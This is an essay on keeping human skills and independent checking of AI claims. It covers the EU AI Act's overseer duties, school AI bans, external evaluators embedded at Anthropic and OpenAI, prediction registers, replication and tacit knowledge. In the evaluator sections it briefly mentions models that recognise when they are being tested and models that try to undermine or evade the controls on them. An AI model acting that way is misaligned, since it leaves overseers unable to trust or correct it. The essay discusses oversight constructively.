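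These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work. It also doesn't specify how to verify that they could manage while an automated component was unavailable. A hospital that appoints a radiologist with 20 years' experience in 2028 may not know in 2038 whether she can still find what the AI misses, even though Article 26 arguably disqualifies an overseer who has lost the necessary competence.

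To fill this gap, organisations could adapt the annual operating test for reactor operators. They could test their overseers every year on new cases, with and without the AI, and include some in which the AI's answer is known to be wrong. The test would take each overseer perhaps a day, and organisations would learn more from it than from a certificate of attendance at a course on automation bias.

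### Schools

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, according to *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (Education Week, September 2026).

A ban on AI is hard to enforce at home and doesn't show what students have learned. A supervised test without AI shows what they can do, however they learned to do it. Schools could therefore allow AI for some homework and still find out whether students can write an essay or solve an equation alone. The tests need to be frequent enough for teachers to step in before students have spent the year handing their work to a chatbot.

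Yao (2026) argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that a polished essay is no longer reliable evidence of understanding, now that AI can write one. Yao proposes assessing whether students can account for work they have done with AI. For example, a teacher could ask a student to explain an essay's central claim and defend it against an objection. This tests judgment that an unaided writing test might miss, but at fifteen minutes per student, assessing 120 students takes 30 hours.

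Research hasn't yet settled whether banning AI is better than restricting particular uses. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect, according to *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did their work, but neither use helped consistently.

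New York's approach seems easier to defend. Young children are still learning to read, write and calculate, skills they need to judge almost anything an AI produces. Older students also need practice in finding an AI's mistakes. Teachers in Los Angeles could perhaps provide some of this practice by handing out AI-written essays with errors, but their students couldn't practise asking follow-up questions or testing an answer themselves.

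### Which skills to keep

Societies should probably let some skills lapse. At a *Newsweek* event, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, recalled an earlier worry that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. But 15 or 20 years later, surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. "We are smart enough, ultimately, to find solutions to these things," Chehade said, though he added that people have to work towards them.

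This case shows that a skill can become less necessary, but not that losing skills is generally safe. Chehade picked a case that turned out well, and "many" complications does not mean all of them. While the newer methods were improving, hospitals presumably still had older surgeons who could operate the traditional way. If those surgeons had all retired at the start, patients might have died before the better methods arrived.

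Surgeons could also see from whether patients recovered if the new methods worked, so hospitals could discover that they needed open surgery less often. But nobody can check a twenty-year policy forecast in time to learn whether AI has become good enough that we no longer need people who understand forecasting.

A reasonable test for whether to maintain a skill is whether people need it to catch errors that nothing else would catch in time. To apply the test, an organisation would list the serious errors an AI could make in a task and ask what else would reveal each one before it caused harm. The test should also cover the skills needed to correct errors, since noticing internal bleeding is of little use if nobody can stop it.

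| Work that AI takes over | What else would catch an error in time | Skill to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a drug dose | A simple program can repeat the arithmetic | Noticing that a dose is implausible for this patient |
| Choosing an acne cream | The skin usually fails to improve, and a doctor can change the treatment | Recognising other conditions that look like acne |
| Checking for rare drug interactions | Often nothing, because most patients who take a risky combination feel fine | Judging interactions without the AI |
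| Forecasting a policy's effects over twenty years | Nothing, for the effects in later years | Finding bad assumptions |

The test has a weakness, which is that it covers only errors people have already thought of. People with broad experience sometimes notice that something is wrong before they can say what it is, and relying on the test would undervalue this ability. This is a reason to keep somewhat more skill than the test indicates, particularly where an unexpected error could be disastrous.

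Yao would object that the test makes learning depend on AI's faults, so the case for learning weakens as AI improves. Even if an AI carried out every task perfectly, people would still have to decide what it should aim for and challenge decisions made with its help. This seems right, but the test can cover much of it by counting a perfect answer to the wrong question as an error. If a minister asks which housing policy costs least and the AI answers correctly, advisers may still need to point out that the cheapest policy leaves the most people homeless. Yao also values taking part in a practice for what it teaches people about judging and justifying things together. The test doesn't measure this benefit, which may be reason enough to keep some skills.

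More people need a skill when it must be used quickly. A few specialists might answer questions about rare drug interactions for a whole country, but a surgeon who can stop a sudden bleed has to be in the building. People affected by an AI's decisions must also be able to reach someone with the relevant skill. Yao warns that a society can keep a few experts and still leave most people with no practical way to get reasons for a decision or have it corrected.

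## Independent checking of AI claims over decades

A pharmacist who stays in practice can catch a chatbot's mistake about two drugs, but the patient still has to trust the pharmacist. The pharmacist relies on reference works, and perhaps on whoever tested the chatbot. Even if a society kept every skill worth keeping, most people would depend on a few checkers for almost everything. So we need to know what makes those checkers trustworthy, and whether their replacements will be trustworthy too.

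### What checkers need

Four requirements seem necessary:

- access to the AI system and its records;
- independence from the company that made it;
- freedom to publish what they find;
- a supply of competent successors.

Checkers need access to AI companies because some reasons to distrust a system are visible only from inside. Anyone can question a chatbot, but only its developer's records show which answers were rewarded in training, or whether the test questions leaked into the training data. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the company uses the model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Since models can increasingly recognise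 when they are being tested, records of ordinary use are also valuable.

Independence matters in checking AI claims, as it does in checking any expert's, because a checker with a stake in the answer may slant it.

An evaluator's failure to report a fault is stronger evidence that a system is sound when the evaluator can publish freely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a serious fault, and an evaluator would find the fault 80% of the time. If the evaluator can publish freely and reports no fault, the chance falls to about 2%. If the developer can secretly block half of the unfavourable findings, it falls only to about 6%. A developer whose system has no serious fault therefore gains by giving up the power to block findings.

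Successors matter because people rely on AI systems for longer than any one team of evaluators is likely to last.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

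METR's work shows what outside checkers can add when they have access to private material. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

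METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic on more serious matters. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

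Redactions limit how far readers can check an independent assessment. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that its release could accelerate other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to defer to METR on the main conclusions.

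One remedy is to let a second reader see the full version. Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report, and the company declined because of commercial sensitivity. Byrne (2026) replied on December 4 that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and he asked for a copy by December 11. His argument seems right, though the committee would need its own technical advisers to judge the report.

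Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will, and some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR discloses. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit.

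METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that it doesn't just approve whatever Anthropic does, but they can't show what METR would do if a finding threatened its access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that the need for good relations with the companies shaped the process, which let companies leave silently. That option can bias what the public sees, because the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to use it.

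### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed subject. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

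Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable (statement quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo may publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find it in the records, Apollo can't publish it, but it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

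NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could easily deter an employee with something embarrassing to report. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

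Mowshowitz approves of the four organisations but concludes that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. He thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings.

So far, these arrangements do little to train successors because they are too short, though they may last long enough to find a fault. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit.

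Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture have formed a partnership in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This could train many evaluators, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and Anthropic is paying it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, every developer would pay into a fund and somebody else would choose the evaluators, so evaluators would not lose their next contract for writing a harsh report.

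### The European Commission's powers

A company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave, whereas a public authority can insist on staying. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the market. It can also fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

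Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model to investigate large-scale risks, or to check whether the developer complies with the law when its documents don't settle the question. The Commission can demand technical access, including to source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The developer can't veto their conclusions. But the Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, so the public may see even less of an evaluation than it sees of METR's reports.

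The Commission's main strengths are therefore legal authority and financial independence, which the embedded evaluators most lack. It also has a permanent staff, which should make succession easier if it can compete with AI companies on pay. Its weakness is likely to be expertise. METR's technical assistance to the Commission's AI Office helps, but it means that two checks that look separate may depend on some of the same people, and the Commission may share any blind spot METR has.

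METR also reports that AI companies have given it free access to their models, which it uses in its evaluations, research and engineering. Evaluators probably have to use AI tools, because without them they would soon fall behind. But evaluators can lose skills by relying on AI, as doctors can, and nobody seems to be testing whether they do.

### Records of where claims come from

Evaluators inside AI companies mostly look for dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade oversight. They don't check whether a model is right about rare drug interactions or the effects of a housing subsidy. Checking such claims requires evidence about medicine and housing, which many people would have to collect and share.

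Marchal and colleagues call for technical systems that record provenance, meaning where a claim came from. The record for an answer about two drugs might include the model version, the date, the pages the model used and any changes a person made. The developer could add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that no longer matches if someone alters the record.

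A signed provenance record shows who issued it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the claim is true. Such records mainly help people count independent sources. If six websites warn against a drug combination and all six warnings trace back to one chatbot's answer, a pharmacist can treat them as one source. Provenance records help less when a model answers from its training, because such answers usually have no single origin.

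Developers and publishers would have to pay for keeping records of AI claims, since they hold the information. Storage is cheap, but a record that exposes mistakes helps readers more than it helps the company, so companies will probably keep good records only if the law or large customers require it. Private conversations, such as a patient's questions about drugs, should be kept out of public archives.

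### Registers of AI predictions

A public register would record AI predictions before anyone knows the outcome, then score them. Each entry would need a date, a probability, and a rule for deciding whether the prediction came true. The Brier score, a common scoring method, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A system that gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

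This rule rewards honest probabilities. If events of some kind happen 80% of the time, a system that gives them a probability of 80% will average a score of 0.16, while one that gives them 100% will average a worse score of 0.20.

Registration in advance stops developers from advertising only their successes. If 32 systems guess the answers to five yes-or-no questions at random, on average one of them will get all five right. A company that publicised only that system could make it look skilled.

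Medicine offers some evidence that registers change what people report. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, 57% found a significant benefit, compared with 8% of the 25 published afterwards. Other things changed over this period, including the standard of ordinary care, but a drop this large suggests that researchers had previously been choosing which results to emphasise.

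If events that a system calls 80% likely happen only 70% of the time, a register needs about 140 independent predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting enough results is easy with one-year forecasts but takes much longer with twenty-year forecasts. Forecasts about one country are also not independent, because a single recession can make them all wrong.

Governments could pay for a register, as they pay for official statistics, or fund it by charging a fee to any company that wants to sell forecasts to public bodies. The second option would also require companies without a record to start building one. The people who decide whether a prediction came true should not work for the company that made it.

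### Funded replication

Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether the result holds. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports replications of 100 psychology studies. Of the replications, 36% found a statistically significant effect, compared with 97% of the originals, a gap that even careful reading of the original papers could not have revealed.

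AI makes replication more important because it can produce new claims much faster than experiments can test them. An AI system might analyse a thousand medical datasets in a day, but a laboratory might need a year to find out whether one of the results holds in new patients. Rerunning the system's code on the same data is much faster, but it would catch only mistakes in the computation.

Researchers usually gain little by repeating other people's work, so somebody has to pay them to do it. A research funder could set aside 2% of its budget for checking AI-produced findings, divided between findings chosen at random and those with the highest stakes. The random checks would show how often each kind of finding fails, which users need to know to decide how far to trust the next one. The high-stakes checks would catch more of the errors that matter, but would distort estimates of how common errors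 are. Both would keep laboratories in practice at running experiments without relying on an AI's account of what they should find.

### Knowledge sanctuaries

Marchal and colleagues also propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. A sanctuary could be an institution where people collect evidence and reason about it without AI, such as a medical library that accepts only material with traceable human authors and data. It could also be a university department that trains some of its students entirely without AI.

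A sanctuary, where people train without AI, could serve as a comparison. For example, a health service can find out whether pharmacists trained with AI catch fewer planted errors only if it can compare them with pharmacists trained without it. The sanctuary could also supply test answers that no AI system had influenced, which would keep the evidence for AI's reliability from becoming circular.

Sanctuaries would be expensive, and work without AI is slower and, on many subjects, less accurate. People in them should therefore mostly produce tests and train successors instead of treating patients. Students might also worry about falling behind. Hardly any company would pay for a sanctuary, because the benefit goes to everyone who relies on AI, including its competitors. This makes public funding reasonable, but it also suggests keeping sanctuaries small. If a country has only one such department,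 it may not survive a bad head, but fifty would probably be wasteful.

### One authority or open dispute

In the case of using AI to suppress misinformation, *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues against having a single body run all of this checking and certify which AI claims are reliable. The designers can't know that a flagged claim is false unless they know that their flagging method is reliable, but they can't know that the method is reliable unless they know that the claims it flags are false.

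Deferring to a consensus of experts only partly solves the problem. Experts sometimes agree for practical reasons while still objecting in private, and political disputes rarely concern the facts least likely to be revised, such as that the Sun is a star. Designers can also test only a tiny sample of an algorithm's decisions. The paper therefore favors many human intermediaries, who pass knowledge from experts to citizens and contest one another's claims. An AI system would be one more intermediary, with no special authority.

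The circularity is less serious than the paper implies, because outcomes and experiments sometimes show who was right. But the case for spreading checking across several groups doesn't depend on the circularity. Suppose a single authority catches 90% of serious false claims, while five smaller groups catch 60% each. If the groups' errors are independent, all five will miss about 1% of these claims, compared with 10% for the authority.

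Having several groups check AI claims also leads to more false disputes. If five independent groups each wrongly dispute 5% of true claims, about 23% of true claims will be disputed by at least one group. A patient can't tell which disputes to take seriously, and a company with a dangerous product can exploit this by funding doubt, as tobacco companies did. The advantage of having several groups disappears if they aren't independent. For example, five newspapers that all rely on the same METR report will miss any error that METR missed.

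For AI systems, the best arrangement probably combines the two. Only a body with legal power can force a company to open its records, but others can help interpret them. That body could give several competing groups access to the same evidence, under the same confidentiality rules, and publish their disagreements. Mathematicians did something similar in November 2026, when many of them separately checked the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That was easier because the files were public.

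Dispersing the work of checking AI claims also requires skill outside specialist bodies. Yao argues that teachers, clinicians and public officials need enough independent judgment to avoid approving AI claims without scrutiny. For example, a doctor needs to understand a dispute between two evaluators to help a patient decide which of them to believe.

### What practice preserves and records do not

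Any of these institutions could keep its building, budget and archive for decades while losing the ability to do its job. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied this danger in the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they interviewed people from the laboratories to find out how much of the designers' skill was tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and from one another and can't fully put it into words.

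Nuclear weapons designers used computer programs to predict how a weapon would behave, but the programs were approximate, so designers had to judge whether a prediction was good enough or whether a small design change would matter. They developed this judgment over years of working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with the results of nuclear tests. The United States stopped testing in 1992, so later designers could still run the programs but could no longer learn from new tests when to distrust them.

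MacKenzie and Spinardi also found that countries had struggled to copy one another's bombs. British scientists had worked on the wartime American project, but Britain still took more than five years to get from its decision to build a bomb, in January 1947, to its first test, in October 1952. This is weaker evidence than the interviews, because much of that time went into producing plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons could in a sense be "uninvented". People could reinvent them, probably more easily than the first time, but not from documents alone.

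The United States later lost part of this knowledge by accident. In the 1980s a plant in Tennessee made a secret material, codenamed Fogbank, for warheads carried by submarines. When the government wanted to refurbish the warheads two decades later, it could no longer make the material. The US Government Accountability Office (2009) reported that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Recovering the technique cost about $69 million and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

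Better records might not have been enough. According to the Los Alamos laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2009), engineers rebuilt the process and followed it, but the new material was faulty. They eventually discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity, which came from a chemical in the raw ingredients. Modern cleaning methods removed the chemical. The original workers didn't know it mattered, so they couldn't have written it down or taught it to anyone.

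Records can preserve only what people noticed and thought worth recording. Continued practice can also preserve methods that work for reasons nobody understands, but only until someone changes the equipment or the ingredients. The people who rebuilt Fogbank learned why the process worked, which the original workers never knew. An institution can get the same benefit without a crisis by asking newcomers to redo important work from the records every few years, while the people who first did it can still be asked what is missing.

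### What successors would need to judge a twenty-year forecast

Suppose that in 2026 an AI system advising a minister forecasts a 70% chance that a housing subsidy will make homelessness in 2046 at least a quarter lower than it would otherwise be. By 2046 the minister, the advisers and the model will probably be gone. An institution would have to begin preparing now if their successors are to learn anything from the forecast.

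Checking the forecast would require storing more than the forecast itself. It compares the future with a world in which the subsidy never existed, which nobody will be able to observe. If the government introduces the subsidy in some randomly chosen districts a few years before others, it can at least measure the early effects. Statisticians should also keep the 2026 definition of homelessness, because a government could otherwise meet the target by changing how it counts homeless people.

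| What successors will want to know | What to store in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whether the prediction came true | Its exact wording, probability and definitions, with data from districts that got the subsidy later |
| Whether the reasoning failed or an assumption did | Each assumption about rents, wages and interest rates, in figures |
| What the model would have predicted in other circumstances | Its forecasts for a few thousand combinations of those assumptions |
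| Whether it was better than a cheap alternative | Rival forecasts, including one that simply extends past trends |
| Whether anyone saw the problem coming | The objections that advisers raised at the time |

The third row deals with the model's disappearance. The institution could ask the developer to deposit a copy of the model, but developers guard their models closely, and someone would have to keep the software working for twenty years. It is much easier to record the model's answers to a few thousand questions before the developer withdraws it. If interest rates then turn out to be 6% instead of 3%, successors can look up what the model would have predicted at 6%. If that prediction also fails, they can't attribute the error to interest rates.

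Testing should start long before 2046. If the forecast implies that rents in subsidised districts will stay within 2% of rents elsewhere until 2029, but the gap reaches 10%, advisers have reason to doubt the later years as well. The final result alone will be weak evidence of the forecaster's reliability, because a well-calibrated 70% forecast fails three times in ten. Future advisers need to judge it as part of a record of a hundred or more forecasts, preferably from several countries. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility already compares its economic forecasts with outcomes every year and publishes the results, but those forecasts usually look only about five years ahead.

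The hardest part is teaching people to judge such forecasts, because the feedback comes so slowly. During a thirty-year career, someone will see the results only of twenty-year forecasts made in the first ten years. An archive can make up for some of this. In 2046, a trainee could study 200 forecasts from 2026 in a year, writing down which assumptions look weak in each before reading the outcome. Teachers would have to remove names and dates where they could, since a trainee who knows there was a recession in 2031 will easily spot the forecasts that ignored that possibility. They could also plant errors in some forecasts to test whether trainees can find mistakes in the reasoning as well as recognize when a forecast failed through bad luck.

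The institution would also have to plan its recruitment. Suppose it needs 12 qualified people, each of whom takes five years to train and then stays for 15. Over the twenty years, it will have to replace 16 people. If half of its trainees leave before they qualify, it will have to hire 32 trainees. As in a hospital pharmacy, the damage from a hiring freeze would show only years later.

Keeping such an archive is cheap compared with a national housing subsidy, but politicians have little reason to pay for evidence that may embarrass them. It would have some protection if parliament, rather than the ministry whose forecasts are under review, controlled its budget and fixed it for ten years at a time. The minister who reads the forecast in 2026 gets almost nothing from the archive except early warnings about rents. If an earlier government had started one in 2006, the minister could now look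 up how often twenty-year housing forecasts come true.
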